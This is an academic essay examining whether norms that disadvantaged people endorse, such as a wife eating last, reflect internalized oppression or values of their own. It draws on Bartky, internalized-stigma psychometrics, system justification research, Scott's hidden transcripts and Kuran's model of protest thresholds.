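Bartky comes closest to the problem of endorsed norms in *Foucault, Femininity, and the Modernization of Patriarchal Power*. The French philosopher Michel Foucault had argued that modern armies, schools and prisons control people by training their bodies, down to how a soldier grips his rifle. His favourite illustration was the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell. The prisoners know he could be watching at any moment, so they police themselves.

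Bartky objected that Foucault wrote as if this discipline were the same for men and women. Women also learn to diet, to sit with their knees together, to smile and to look after their skin. She cites a 1985 newspaper report of a survey of 260 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 27.3 per cent of the women and 5.8 per cent of the men said they were terrified of getting fat. She also reports that Sophia Loren advised women to put sticky tape on their foreheads when alone at home, so that they would notice whenever they frowned.

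No one is in charge of enforcing femininity the way a sergeant is in charge of Foucault's soldiers. Parents, teachers and magazines all play some part, and so do near strangers who tell a fat woman that she has a lovely face and ought to lose weight. Because no one gives orders, Bartky argues, femininity looks natural or freely chosen. Women who don't comply are still penalized, sometimes by losing intimacy or a decent living. *Bribery and Intimidation* (1993), a discussion of Bartky's book, quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that women lived in "a chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined". If that explains why women comply, many may do so without having internalized anything.

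Bartky asks why all women aren't feminists, and thinks neither fear of male violence nor false consciousness is enough to explain it. Her answer depends on her view that to internalize something is to make it part of the structure of the self. A woman who has internalized the standards of feminine beauty looks at herself as a critical man might. She has also worked hard to learn how to meet those standards, and people take pride in what they do well. A feminist who attacks the standards threatens to make this woman's skills worthless. The woman may even feel that she would no longer be a woman without them.

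This explains a good deal without treating anyone as a fool. But someone can be proud of a skill and still dislike the demand for it. An accountant may love finding his way through the tax code and still think the code is a disgrace. He also has a professional interest in keeping it complicated, so one should be a little wary when he says simplification would never work. A woman who has spent twenty years learning to look right has a similar interest in the standards of beauty, as does a philosopher who has spent twenty years criticizing them.

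Bartky's evidence for how far women have internalized these standards is also weak. She quotes women from books about fatness and dieting who were ashamed of their size. One tied a towel round her neck before combing her hair so that she wouldn't see her body in the mirror. Bartky takes the depth of these women's shame as a measure of how far all women have internalized the standards, but it can't show that, because other writers had picked these women out for being unhappy about their weight. Dular and Ward, who find Bartky's work helpful on the whole, warn that people often follow oppressive norms for practical reasons, without believing in them.

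### Low self-esteem, unwanted desires and endorsed norms

Bartky's cases differ in what the person would say about herself, though Bartky tends to write as if people internalized oppression in one way. The woman who runs a household and defers to her husband thinks little of her own abilities. P. has a desire she doesn't want to have. The woman who eats last does so because she has come to endorse the norm that a good wife should.

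An outsider can discount a woman's low estimate of herself by appealing to the facts, which can correct it, at least in principle. The outsider can discount P.'s unwanted desire by appealing to her own values, which count against it, so a friend who helps her resist it is on her side. These appeals may not work against a norm that a woman endorses. The woman who eats last may have all the facts, and her values are what the outsider wants to discount.

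Bartky's account of psychological oppression doesn't fit this woman well. She may have plenty of self-esteem, because she is good at being the kind of wife she admires and her neighbours tell her so. Liebow's remarks about the "good woman" suggest that endorsing the norm could even sustain her self-esteem. Her view of herself need not be fragmented either, since she may want exactly what she approves of. She also faces no double bind if everyone around her says openly that husbands come first, because nobody has told her that she is free and equal. Only mystification might apply, as she may not realize how far the norm serves her husband's interests.

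A defender of Bartky could reply that taking pride in how well one performs a role is different from thinking oneself the equal of others. A butler may know that he is superb at his job and still think himself a lesser being than his employer. The woman, too, may be proud of how she performs her role and still think that others owe her very little. This is a good reply, and it must be true of some women. If she eats last because she believes she is worth less, her pride hides an internalized inferiority of just the kind Bartky describes.

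But she may have a different reason. In some armies the officers eat after their troops, and no officer concludes from this that he is worth less than a private. He thinks his position comes with a duty to go without, and a wife can think the same about hers. The officer has rank and pay to compensate him, and she may have neither, so the arrangement is much less fair to her. That is a reason to condemn the norm, but it doesn't show that she has a low opinion of herself. Someone would have to ask her many questions to find that out.

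Bartky briefly mentions something like an endorsed value. She says many women will resist giving up an aesthetic that defines for them what it is to be beautiful. These women think a certain way of looking is beautiful and want to look that way, without feeling ashamed or divided. Bartky lists this as one more obstacle to feminism but doesn't ask whether the women might have a point.

### From what standpoint does Bartky judge?

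*Bartky, Domination, and the Subject* (1993), an article in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, asked from what standpoint Bartky criticizes women's oppression, and questioned her model of agency and her politics. She invites such questions because she makes so many judgments. She says it is incoherent to fight for women's liberation while accepting conventional standards of feminine appearance. She also treats a girl's first high heels as the modern equivalent of Chinese foot-binding, even though high heels can be taken off.

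Her essays do suggest an answer. At the end of the essay about P., Bartky says that people in P.'s position live out a contradiction in the wider society, which professes justice and equality while most of its relationships remain authoritarian. A critic who points this out appeals to principles that people around her already accept. In the Foucault essay, Bartky rejects the idea that power entirely makes people what they are, because talk of resistance would then make no sense. She thinks resistance begins when women gain more independence and start to question for themselves why they should keep submitting to constant scrutiny.

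This works for P., and for anyone else who believes in equality and finds that her life doesn't match it. But a woman who has never accepted that wives and husbands are equals has no contradiction to notice. Bartky would have to persuade her that they are. That might succeed, but it would mean giving the woman moral reasons, which she could weigh and reject.

Bartky mostly describes what it is like to live in a certain way and hopes that readers will find it familiar. She quotes Fanon's remark that those who recognize themselves in his book "will have made a step forward". When a woman recognizes herself in Bartky's description, that is real evidence from the person best placed to give it. If she says that her life isn't like that, she may be mystified or Bartky may be wrong about her, and we can't tell which from the description.

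## What research on internalized stigma measures

Bartky hoped that readers would recognize themselves in her descriptions, whereas psychologists measure internalized stigma by asking many people to respond to the same statements and scoring their answers. Internalized stigma means applying society's negative view of one's group to oneself. The National Elf Service's *Self stigma interventions for people with schizophrenia* summarizes an influential account by Patrick Corrigan and colleagues, in which a person becomes aware of a stereotype, agrees with it and begins to apply it to herself. A man with schizophrenia may know that many people think he is dangerous but be sure they are wrong, or he may agree that people with schizophrenia tend to be dangerous but think he is an exception. He stigmatizes himself only if he concludes that he is dangerous too.

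### How answers become a score

The Internalized Stigma of Mental Illness scale, or ISMI, has 29 statements, which people rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). *The Latin American version of the internalized stigma of mental illness scale* quotes one about stereotypes: "I can't contribute anything to society because I have a mental illness." Other statements are about feeling like less than a full member of society, avoiding people and suffering discrimination. Five are about resisting stigma. Researchers reverse the scores on these five, so that someone who strongly agrees gets 1 instead of 4. They then add up or average the answers.

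A higher score means more internalized stigma, but researchers disagree about which scores count as high. *Exploring the Representation of Depressive Symptoms and the Influence of Stigma*, which studied Arabic-speaking refugees, describes one method that counts any average above 2.5 as high and another that counts averages up to 3 as moderate at most. *Internalized Stigma, Insight, Social Anxiety and Quality of Life in First-Episode Psychosis* (2026) notes that the scale has no cut-off point, but then uses a total score of 50 as one. Someone could exceed that total with answers averaging about 2, which corresponds to "disagree". A report that a third of patients have high self-stigma is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the cut-off.

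Scales for sexual minorities can be much shorter. One averages ratings from 1 to 6 on only three statements. *Sexual Identity Development Milestones, Latent Profiles, and Proximal Minority Stressors* gives the example "If it were possible, I would choose to be straight." *Untangling Relational Ties*, a study of lesbian and gay couples, used a longer scale that also covers the fear of being found out and the belief that gay people can have only flings.

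For race, *Geosocial networking apps and disordered eating among queer Asian American men* used a scale with statements such as "It's unfair that I was born Asian". There are also scales for colonial mentality, a form of internalized oppression in which people from a colonized country look down on their own culture. *FOBism Unveiled* took one designed for Filipino immigrants and adapted it to Asian immigrants in general, with statements such as "I generally do not like newly arrived (FOBs) Asian immigrants". (FOB stands for "fresh off the boat".)

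Research on women often measures self-objectification, which is close to Bartky's example of the woman who sees herself as the whistling men see her. Zurbriggen (2013), in *Objectification, Self-Objectification, and Societal Change*, explains that psychologists look for whether people focus on how their bodies look to others instead of what their bodies can do. A woman who cared more about looking slim than being strong would score high, but a fashion model might answer that way for professional reasons.

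### Scores and distress

People who score higher on measures of internalized stigma tend to be more distressed. *Internalized homophobia and internalizing mental health problems* (Newcomb and Mustanski, 2010) combined 31 studies of 5,831 lesbian, gay and bisexual people and found a small to moderate link between internalized homophobia and symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Relationships between internalized stigma and depression and suicide risk among queer youth* (Williams, Hall and colleagues, 2023) gives the correlation as 0.27.

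A correlation of 0 would mean that stigma scores were no help in predicting symptoms, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they predicted symptoms perfectly. At 0.27, if stigma and symptom scores both follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people in the upper half of stigma scores will have more symptoms than the typical participant, compared with about 41 of every 100 in the lower half. A difference of that size matters for public health, but one person's stigma score is a poor guide to that person's symptoms.

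More recent reviews have found similar results. *Internalised homonegativity and depressive symptoms* (Mercan, Güvenç Erdoğan and Cingöz Ulu, 2025) combined 95 results from 13 countries and found a correlation of 0.30 between internalized stigma and depression. The correlation was no weaker in countries that are more accepting of sexual minorities, though that doesn't tell us whether people in hostile countries internalize more stigma. Williams and colleagues reviewed 22 American studies of young people and found correlations with depression of 0.19 to 0.24. The correlation with suicide attempts was only 0.02, but few of the studies had examined suicide.

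Research on internalized racism has produced similar numbers. Gale, Pieterse and colleagues (2020) combined 29 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Internalized Racial Oppression and Health-Related Outcomes* and found correlations of 0.26 with poor mental health and 0.11 with poor physical health. The largest review so far, *Internalized racism, stress, and health* (2025), covered 149 studies and 38,650 people and found a correlation of 0.23 with poor mental health. The correlation with physical health was weaker and disappeared after adjustment for factors such as age, gender and ethnic group. *Racism as a Determinant of Health* also found a correlation of 0.23 between poor mental health and the racism that people reported experiencing, so internalized racism seems to be about as strongly associated with distress as racism from other people is.

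*Correlates and consequences of internalized stigma for people living with mental illness* (Livingston and Boyd, 2010) reviewed 127 articles and combined the data from 45 of them. People who scored higher on internalized stigma tended to have less hope, lower self-esteem and more severe symptoms, and were less likely to keep to their treatment. Age, sex and other demographic characteristics didn't reliably predict who would score high.

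Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they don't establish that internalized stigma makes people ill. Someone who is depressed for other reasons may well come to think badly of everything about herself, including her sexuality. Livingston and Boyd complained that too few researchers had followed people over time.

Some of the correlation may also come from how psychologists word the statements. In *Unpacking the Internalized Homonegativity–Health Relationship*, Lefevor and colleagues (2023) combined 68 studies of internalized homonegativity, another name for internalized homophobia. They found stronger links with health when the scale included distress. A scale that asks people whether being gay makes them miserable will predict misery because it partly measures misery. Lefevor and colleagues recommend scales that leave distress out, such as the three-statement scale.

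### Stigma and self-esteem

Psychologists long assumed that people who are looked down on will look down on themselves. In 1989 Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major checked this against the data and seldom found the predicted differences in self-esteem. In UC Santa Barbara's *Lessons in Self-Worth*, Major says that members of stigmatized groups often have self-esteem as high as that of advantaged groups, or higher.

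Later research has mostly supported them, at least for Black Americans. *Adolescent Self-esteem* drew on 18 annual surveys of American school students, beginning in 1991. African American students had the highest self-esteem, followed by white, Hispanic and Asian American students. Research on all ages has found the same order. The average Black American scores higher than about 57 per cent of white Americans, a lead that first appeared in the 1980s. If stigma simply lowered self-esteem, Black Americans should be near the bottom. Cultural differences in how people talk about themselves probably explain more of the pattern than stigma does.

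This is compatible with the research on internalized racism, which compares people within a group. *Internalized racism and personal self-esteem among ethnoracial minoritized groups* (2025) combined 54 samples, totaling 15,548 participants, and found that people who had internalized more racism tended to have somewhat lower self-esteem (a correlation of −0.22). Both findings can be true if many Black Americans reject what racists say about them, while those who accept it think less of themselves.

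The preprint of *Internalized Racism and Personal Self-Esteem among Ethnoracial Minoritized Groups* also reports that the link was stronger for self-hatred than for agreement with negative stereotypes about the group, and stronger when the statements were about oneself. This fits the suspicion that the woman who eats last may endorse a norm that ranks wives below husbands and still think well of herself.

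Crocker and Major proposed three ways people protect their self-esteem. One is to compare themselves with others in the same position. Working women tend to compare their wages with other women's, and so are often as satisfied with their pay as men who earn more. Another is to blame a rejection on discrimination, which Major points out is often correct. But on the ISMI, a patient who agrees that "People discriminate against me because I have a mental illness" gets a higher score for internalized stigma, even though she may be reporting a fact about her employer, and recognizing it may protect her self-esteem.

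People also protect themselves by changing what they value. Major gives the example of physically disabled people who come to care more about intellectual ability than physical prowess. Stigma helped cause this value, yet hardly anyone would tell a disabled chess player that her love of the game is not really hers. It would be strange to discount a value that stigma helped cause only when it does the person no good. A critic who wants to discount the wife's value but respect the chess player's needs some other difference between them. The obvious difference is that the wife's value helps keep an unjust arrangement going, but that doesn't settle whether the value is hers.

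### Counting a moral belief as internalized stigma

Several scales count agreement with a traditional norm as part of internalized stigma. *Relationships of familial sexual stigma and family support with internalized homonegativity* explains that one part of the longer scale for lesbians and gay men measures the tendency to treat sexual stigma as part of one's "value system and identity". *Different Dimensions* (2016) analysed the answers of 261 African American men who have sex with men in the southeastern United States and found that the statements formed two groups, one about affirming gay life and the other about "personal and moral homonegativity".

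A gay Catholic may be celibate because he believes that sex belongs only in a marriage between a man and a woman. He may have absorbed other people's contempt for gay men, or he may have thought about his church's teaching for years and accepted it, along with its teaching on divorce. He would score high on the moral statements in an internalized stigma scale either way. A psychologist who calls his score internalized oppression has assumed that the belief is a symptom, which a philosopher who wants to discount the belief has to prove.

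Some evidence suggests that such people differ from others with high scores. *Sexual minorities who reject an LGBT identity* (2021) compared people who call themselves lesbian, gay or bisexual with people who reject those labels. Those who rejected the labels were more religious, scored higher on internalized homonegativity and reported lower life satisfaction, but they were no more depressed or anxious. *Is Conservative Religiousness Inherently Associated with Poorer Health for Sexual Minorities?* (2021), a study of 1,317 people, found that the link between internalized homonegativity and depression varied with how active people were in their religion. Their health also depended on how far they had resolved the conflict between their faith and sexuality.

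This suggests that some of the harm comes from the conflict rather than from the belief alone. The evidence is far from conclusive, though, because people who found the combination unbearable may already have left their churches. Those who stayed would then be healthier, on average, than the whole group that had received the teaching.

The same problem arises with political and historical beliefs. *Internalized Racism and Asian American Mental Health* surveyed 430 Asian Americans and treated "internalized meritocracy" as a form of internalized racism, alongside a sense of racial inferiority. An Asian American shopkeeper who thinks hard work usually pays off may be wrong, but people will call the same belief a political opinion when his white neighbour holds it. *Colonial Mentality and Diabetes Self‐Management in Filipino Americans* lists "colonial debt", meaning tolerance of past and present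 oppression, as one component of colonial mentality. Zurbriggen describes a stronger version, in which colonized people feel they owe the colonizers for civilizing them, and that does sound like internalized contempt. But a Filipino historian who concludes that American rule improved the schools has made a claim that other historians can check.

Even in the short scale that leaves out distress, every statement treats internalized homonegativity as a desire to be exclusively heterosexual, according to *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*. But a gay man in a country that jails gay men might well choose to be straight if he could, without thinking anything is wrong with him. Like the woman who eats last because asking for more would make things worse, he would be trying to avoid harm.

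Psychologists do test whether their scales are valid. Kerry, Pfister and Krüger (2025), in *Psychometric inspection of an internalized homonegativity measure*, gave seven statements to 988 gay, lesbian and bisexual people in Switzerland and found that the statements essentially measured one thing and worked equally well in German and French. But a consistent religious outlook can also produce consistent answers, so statistics of this kind can't distinguish an absorbed prejudice from a considered belief.

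Asking people what they think of the questions can help. In *Being more satisfied with romantic relationship status*, researchers consulted people who had experienced psychosis before using the ten-item ISMI, then added a note acknowledging that not everyone who experiences psychosis considers themselves mentally ill.

### Should psychologists call it "internalized"?

Some psychologists object to the term "internalized racism" because it seems to place the fault in the people racism harms. Building on earlier work by Mark Tappan, Banks and Stephens (2018), in *Reframing Internalized Racial Oppression and Charting a way Forward*, prefer "appropriated racial oppression". They want the name to make clear that Black people took racist ideas from the society around them. Versey, Cogburn and colleagues (2019), in *Appropriated racial oppression*, agree and extend the term to white people, who take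 up the same ideas and can also suffer from them.

Both papers reconsider the doll studies that Kenneth and Mamie Clark began in the 1930s. The Clarks showed Black children a white doll and a Black doll and asked questions such as which one was good. Most chose the white doll, and many people took this as proof that the children hated themselves. The studies influenced the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against school segregation. But a child who points to the white doll may only be showing that she knows which doll people around her think is good. As Versey and colleagues put it, acknowledging the social value of whiteness "is not equivalent to embodying those ideals". An interviewer who asks a village woman who ought to eat first could likewise mistake her knowledge of what people around her think for her own view.

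Banks and Stephens also show that an act can reveal little about its motive. They imagine two Asian women who have surgery to make their eyelids look more European. One thinks that white women are the natural beauties and that she is ugly. The other may think that racism isn't going away and that this is one barrier she can remove. Only the first has adopted a demeaning belief about her group, although both are responding to the same prejudice.

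But Banks and Stephens count both of them as cases of appropriated oppression. They also include a Black woman who rejects the idea that Black people are inferior and pushes herself to be perfect to disprove it, and they say that everyone in an oppressed group has some relationship to these ideas. Versey and colleagues define the term to include any instinctive or deliberate reaction to ideals of whiteness. That may be a good way to study how people cope with racism, but because the term covers both accepting an idea and fighting it, the fact that it applies to someone is no reason to discount what they say.

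The new name may not prevent blame either. "Appropriating" an idea sounds more deliberate than "internalizing" it, because to appropriate something is to take it for oneself. Readers who want to blame Black people for their own disadvantage can do so under either name. Writers who keep the old name can avoid blaming them by saying where the ideas came from.

### When scores fall

If internalized stigma hides people's real values, reducing it should change what they say they value. There is little evidence on whether it does. *Family Support and Sociocultural Factors on Depression* reports that sexual minority men whose internalized homophobia declined over time tended to have better health. Following people over time is more informative than a single survey, but something else, such as a kind partner or a move to a friendlier city, might account for both the decline and the better health.

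Experiments could separate these causes, but they have often been small. *Empirical Studies of Self-Stigma Reduction Strategies* reviewed 14 studies of ways to reduce self-stigma, mostly among people with mental illness. Six had 50 participants or fewer, and only four had more than 100. In 2024, Nguyen, Anderson and Pepping noted in *A systematic review and research agenda of internalized sexual stigma* that nobody had yet brought together the research on what influences internalized sexual stigma over time.

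Larger experiments would need to ask participants about their moral beliefs before and after, separately from measuring stigma and health, because a stigma score can fall without any change in a person's values. The celibate Catholic might stop wishing that he were straight and accept his attractions, yet still believe what his church teaches. His score on the three statements would drop. Another man might leave the church and decide that its teaching is wrong, but still wish he were straight because his parents no longer speak to him. His score might not change at all, even though his values had changed a great deal.

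Even a change in values would need interpreting. If a woman went through a programme on self-worth and then stopped believing that wives should eat last, the programme might have freed her from a belief that was never her own, or persuaded her to give up one that was. Other people helped shape both her old view and her new one, her mother by example and the psychologist through the programme.

Suppose a psychologist wrote a scale for wives, with statements such as "A good wife eats after her husband". If a few thousand women answered it, the psychologist could learn whether those who agree are more depressed, whether they feel torn, and whether agreement is more common where wives have no income of their own. A strong link with depression would be a good reason to worry about the norm and to offer help. But a woman who sincerely believes in eating last would strongly agree with every statement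 and get the highest possible score. The psychologist would then know that she holds the norm, which she already says she does, but not whether it is her own.

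## Whether disadvantaged people believe in the order that disadvantages them

A psychologist who surveys wives also needs them to answer honestly. A woman whose mother-in-law is listening in the next room has good reason to agree that a good wife eats last, whether or not she believes it. If most of the women who agree are only being careful, few of them hold a sincere value that anyone could discount.

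Many theorists have assumed that disadvantaged people believe in the order that disadvantages them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "dominant ideology thesis", which developed from Marx and Engels's remark about ruling ideas. According to this thesis, subordinate classes stay subordinate because they largely adopt beliefs that serve the ruling class. But people at the bottom might accept the order yet obey mainly because they have to, or they might reject it and obey anyway.

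### A motive to defend the system

In *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, Jost and Banaji (1994) made the idea testable. They asked why people in disadvantaged groups often share the negative stereotypes of their own group. Earlier psychologists thought that people stereotype others to protect their own self-esteem or to make their own group look good. Neither motive explains why a factory worker would think factory workers are stupid, or why white, Black and Hispanic Americans held much the same stereotypes of one another, as Triandis and colleagues found in 1982.

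Jost and Banaji proposed that people also justify the social, economic and political arrangements they live under, even when this does them some harm. They defined false consciousness as holding beliefs that are "contrary to one's personal or group interest" and help keep oneself or one's group disadvantaged. Even a true belief can meet this definition, such as the warehouse packer's belief that his boss would sack him for striking.

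Jost (2019) explains in *A quarter century of system justification theory* that believing their society is fair reduces people's uncertainty, sense of threat and friction with others. Jost cites Robert Lane's interviews with American blue-collar workers, who found it less painful to think that a just society had put them in their proper place than to think that an unjust one was exploiting them.

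According to Jost, the motive to defend a system is stronger when the system seems inescapable or very old, when people depend on it, and when someone attacks it. For example, Americans of both parties viewed Donald Trump's election more favorably a week after his inauguration than a week before.

Jost lists 38 experiments on criticism and threat. In a typical one, Americans read that their country was either declining or doing well and then judged other people. Those who read about decline rated powerful people as more intelligent and obese people as lazier. Kakimoto and colleagues (2026) ran two similar experiments in Japan and found no such effects, according to *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Japanese participants may differ from American ones, but the result is a reason to be cautious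 about the other experiments.

### Do the worst off defend it most?

If believing that society is fair makes a low position in it easier to bear, poor people have the most to gain from the belief. Jost and three colleagues tested this in 2003 with four American surveys. Low-income and African American respondents were more willing than others to restrict criticism of the government. Low-income Latinos trusted government officials more than high-income Latinos did. In one survey, more than 80 per cent of the poorest respondents agreed that large income differences are necessary to get people to work hard.

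Larger studies have mostly found the reverse. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in all. On average, low-status people saw the system as less legitimate than high-status people did, or about equally legitimate. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* analysed data from 12,788 people in 30 countries and also found that people who rated their own status higher saw the system as more legitimate.

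In 2021 Buchel and colleagues reported evidence from 28 countries, particularly very unequal ones, for the hypothesis that people of lower status defend the social system more than people of higher status do. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis*, reanalyzed data from the same 48,802 respondents. They found that people of higher status often defended the system more, even where inequality was high, although inequality sometimes narrowed the gap.

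One exception comes from a New Zealand survey of 6,162 people, in which Asian and Pacific respondents thought relations between ethnic groups were fairer than Europeans did. But they supported the political system as a whole no more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it least.

Jost replies that he never expected disadvantaged people to usually be the system's strongest defenders. The 2003 paper already pointed out that self-interest and loyalty to one's group work against the motive to justify the system. In a 2016 survey of 1,500 Americans that Jost cites, richer people defended the system only slightly more than poorer people, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.21. For Jost, the puzzle is why working-class people support the status quo as much as they do.

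This is a fair reply, because comparing rich and poor doesn't show how many poor people accept the order. The gap could be small because nearly everyone believes in the system or because hardly anyone does. But Jost has also given up the prediction that would have been hardest to explain without a special motive. If the poor support the system a little less than the rich do, self-interest and what everybody learns at school might be enough to explain it.

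It is also unclear what people mean when they agree with such statements. A pensioner may trust the government that pays his pension and still think his landlord is exploiting him. A cleaner who agrees that hard work should be rewarded may be complaining about her wages. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that people of every status endorsed the American system's ideals more to promote a better system than to defend the existing one. Low-status people were also more likely to notice that the results fell short of those ideals.

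### Loyalty to a group

Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears doubt that people have a separate motive to justify the system. In their view, a disadvantaged person who seems to defend it may just be acknowledging that other groups rank higher. Or she may be proud of her country, or hope that her own group will rise within the existing order.

Rubin and a colleague had compared disadvantaged people to a football team admitting that it lost. Jost answered that a team that thought the match was unfair would say "We were cheated!" But players can admit they lost and still think someone bribed the referee, so the admission alone doesn't show that they accept the result as fair.

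Jost also doubts that hope explains much. In a small national sample of low-income Americans, 24 per cent thought they might become rich one day, and these optimists defended the system no more than the others. This is good evidence about personal hopes, but Owuamalam and colleagues were writing about hopes for the group. A Black American might expect to stay poor and still expect Black Americans to do better in his grandchildren's time.

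Jost's account predicts that people who identify strongly with a disadvantaged group will defend the system less, because loyalty to the group conflicts with supporting the system. The rival account predicts that they will defend it more, provided that the hierarchy seems stable and legitimate. *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025) combined 84 papers covering 395,855 people. In low-status groups, the correlation between identifying with the group and defending the system was effectively zero (0.01). It was positive only where status differences were stable or legitimate, which fits the rival account better than Jost's, though four of the paper's five authors had already defended the rival account in print.

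A study of New Zealand's 2023 election in *Across borders and time* partly supported both sides. People generally defended the system when it suited them or their group. But among disadvantaged people whose side had lost, feeling that the system was under threat better explained why some kept defending it.

### Quick reactions and hidden feelings

Jost thinks that surveys may understate how far people have accepted a low position, because members of disadvantaged groups feel pressure to sound proud, so he gives weight to the Implicit Association Test. In one version, people sort pictures of Black and white faces and pleasant and unpleasant words using the same keys. If someone is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do, researchers infer a preference for white people. Jost reports that 40 or 50 per cent of a disadvantaged group, and sometimes more,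 favour the advantaged group on such tests. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups*, which covered 715,721 people in 14 countries, also found that disadvantaged people on the whole favoured the advantaged group.

Results vary widely between groups, which the average does not show. Degner, Flöther and Essien (2025), in *Pressured to be proud?*, tested 606 Americans who were gay or lesbian, Black, or overweight. Gay and lesbian participants favoured their own group both on the test and when asked directly. Black participants said they preferred Black people but showed no clear preference on the test. Overweight participants preferred thinner people on the test and said so when asked. Within each group, Degner and colleagues found no consistent link between the pressure people felt to be proud and the preferences they expressed.

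A fast reaction is not an endorsement, since the test includes no questions about what people stand by. Someone may react quickly because they have learned which group other people admire, as the child who pointed to the white doll may have.

### Women and benevolent sexism

Women's views on sexism depend a good deal on the kind of sexism. In *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy* (2000), Peter Glick, Susan Fiske and colleagues reported answers from 15,000 men and women in 19 countries. They distinguished hostile sexism, such as the belief that women exaggerate their problems at work, from benevolent sexism, such as the belief that "women should be cherished and protected by men". Women tended to reject hostile sexism much more firmly than men did, but their views on benevolent sexism were closer to men's. In Cuba, Nigeria, South Africa and Botswana, women agreed with benevolent sexism more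 than men did. Both kinds were more common in countries with greater inequality between the sexes.

Most of these women were agreeing to something like a bargain, in which men provide and protect and women are grateful, rather than to the claim that they were inferior. Where a woman on her own is likely to be poor and unsafe, this may be the best bargain available to her. The villagers in Uttar Pradesh who said that men should eat more because men earn and provide had the same bargain in mind.

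The arrangement can therefore win women's support even if hardly anyone believes that women are contemptible. But the survey can't distinguish a woman who wants a protector because the streets are dangerous from one who thinks men have a duty to protect her anywhere. Only the second woman holds a value that would stay the same if the streets were safer.

### What people say when the powerful aren't listening

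The political scientist James Scott spent two years around 1980 in a Malay village where combine harvesters were putting the poor out of work. Poor villagers were mostly polite to the rich farmers but complained bitterly about them among themselves. Some also worked slowly or stole rice.

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott collected similar evidence about slaves, serfs and low-caste Indians. He distinguished the public transcript, which is what subordinates say in front of the powerful, from the hidden transcript, which is what they say elsewhere. One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in the American South. After her master beat her daughter, she kept quiet until he left, then told a white governess that a day was coming when white people's blood would run like a river. Anyone who saw her only with her master would have thought her a contented servant.

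Scott distinguished two versions of false consciousness. In the thick version, subordinate people believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, they only think their subordination is natural and inevitable, and so resign themselves to it. Scott thought the thick version was untenable. He found the thin version plausible but mistaken, because serfs and slaves have often imagined a world with the ranks reversed or abolished.

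He may have separated resignation from belief too sharply. If Americans felt better about an election result once it could no longer be changed, people may also come to approve of a hierarchy they can't escape. Their approval may be shallow, though, and feeling better about a president over the course of a week is very different from believing that one's own subordination is justified.

Scott allowed that subordinates might really believe in a hierarchy if they could expect to move up it in time, or if their superiors isolated them from one another and watched them closely. He thought such conditions were rare, but a young wife in a South Asian joint household may be close to meeting both. She lives among her husband's relatives, often far from her own, and if she has sons she can expect to be a mother-in-law one day. By Scott's reasoning, she is more likely than most subordinates to believe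 in the rules she follows.

The hidden transcript isn't always honest, either. An enslaved man who praised his master in the slave quarters might have lost his neighbours' trust. Historical records are also skewed towards Scott's view in one respect, because people remember outbursts like Aggy's but don't write down the times a servant went back to the kitchen without resentment.

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued that medieval lords and early capitalists had no good means of spreading their ideas to peasants and workers, who often didn't share them. These ideas mattered more to the rulers. Teachings about marriage, honour and inheritance, for instance, helped landowning families keep their estates intact. Modern societies can spread ideas through schools and television, but Abercrombie and colleagues thought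 the ruling ideas in these societies were too inconsistent to keep anyone subordinate. In their view, workers go to work because they need the wages.

The sociologists' argument is persuasive about class, but it gives no reason to think that customs families pass on are equally hard to spread. A landlord in the thirteenth century had little chance to shape a ploughman's opinions, whereas a mother spends years bringing up the daughter who, by custom, will eat last.

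People can also follow a norm without believing in it or pretending to. Dular and Ward cite the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argues that someone may use an oppressive framework to get along with others without accepting her role in it. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò advises asking why oppressed people act as if a norm were true, rather than why they believe it. A woman might leave her job when her child is born because she thinks mothers belong at home, or because her husband earns more and nurseries are expensive. In the second case, she may never have pretended to think that mothers belong at home.

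### From quiet to consent

Jost sometimes moves quickly from the fact that people rarely rebel to the conclusion that they readily accept their position. In an early chapter, he wrote that even those who lose most from inequality accept it as long as they see it as fair. ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, a summary of his 2020 book, notes that slavery, caste and apartheid all had long periods of stability and "perceived legitimacy", then asks why people are so accepting of injustice. Jost also points out that fewer than one in five people in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand have ever joined a political demonstration.

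American slaveholders paid for patrols to catch runaways, and several states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. Slaveholders would have had little reason to take these precautions if slaves had thought slavery was right. Nor does a lack of demonstrations show that people accept the order they live under, since most people who want lower taxes have never marched for them.

People may stay quiet out of fear, but they may also do so when the danger is small. Suppose the warehouse packer has stopped believing that poor people deserve to be poor, and is sure that a strike would win everyone a raise if most of his colleagues joined. He would get the raise from a successful strike even if he stayed out, but he might lose his job if he joined one that failed. If every packer reasoned this way, there would be no strike, even though all of them wanted one.

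The economist Timur Kuran showed that the absence of public protest can reveal little about what people want. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he imagined ten people who dislike their government to different degrees and differ in how many others must be protesting before they will join. One person will protest alone. Two need two others, and the next six need three, four, five, six, seven and eight. The last needs more than the nine others available. So one person protests and the other nine stay at home.

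Now suppose one of the two people who needed two companions has a bad week and will join with only one. She joins, and the two protesters are enough for the person who still needs two. That makes three, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street. Only one person has changed, and only slightly, but an observer would think the whole country had turned against the government overnight.

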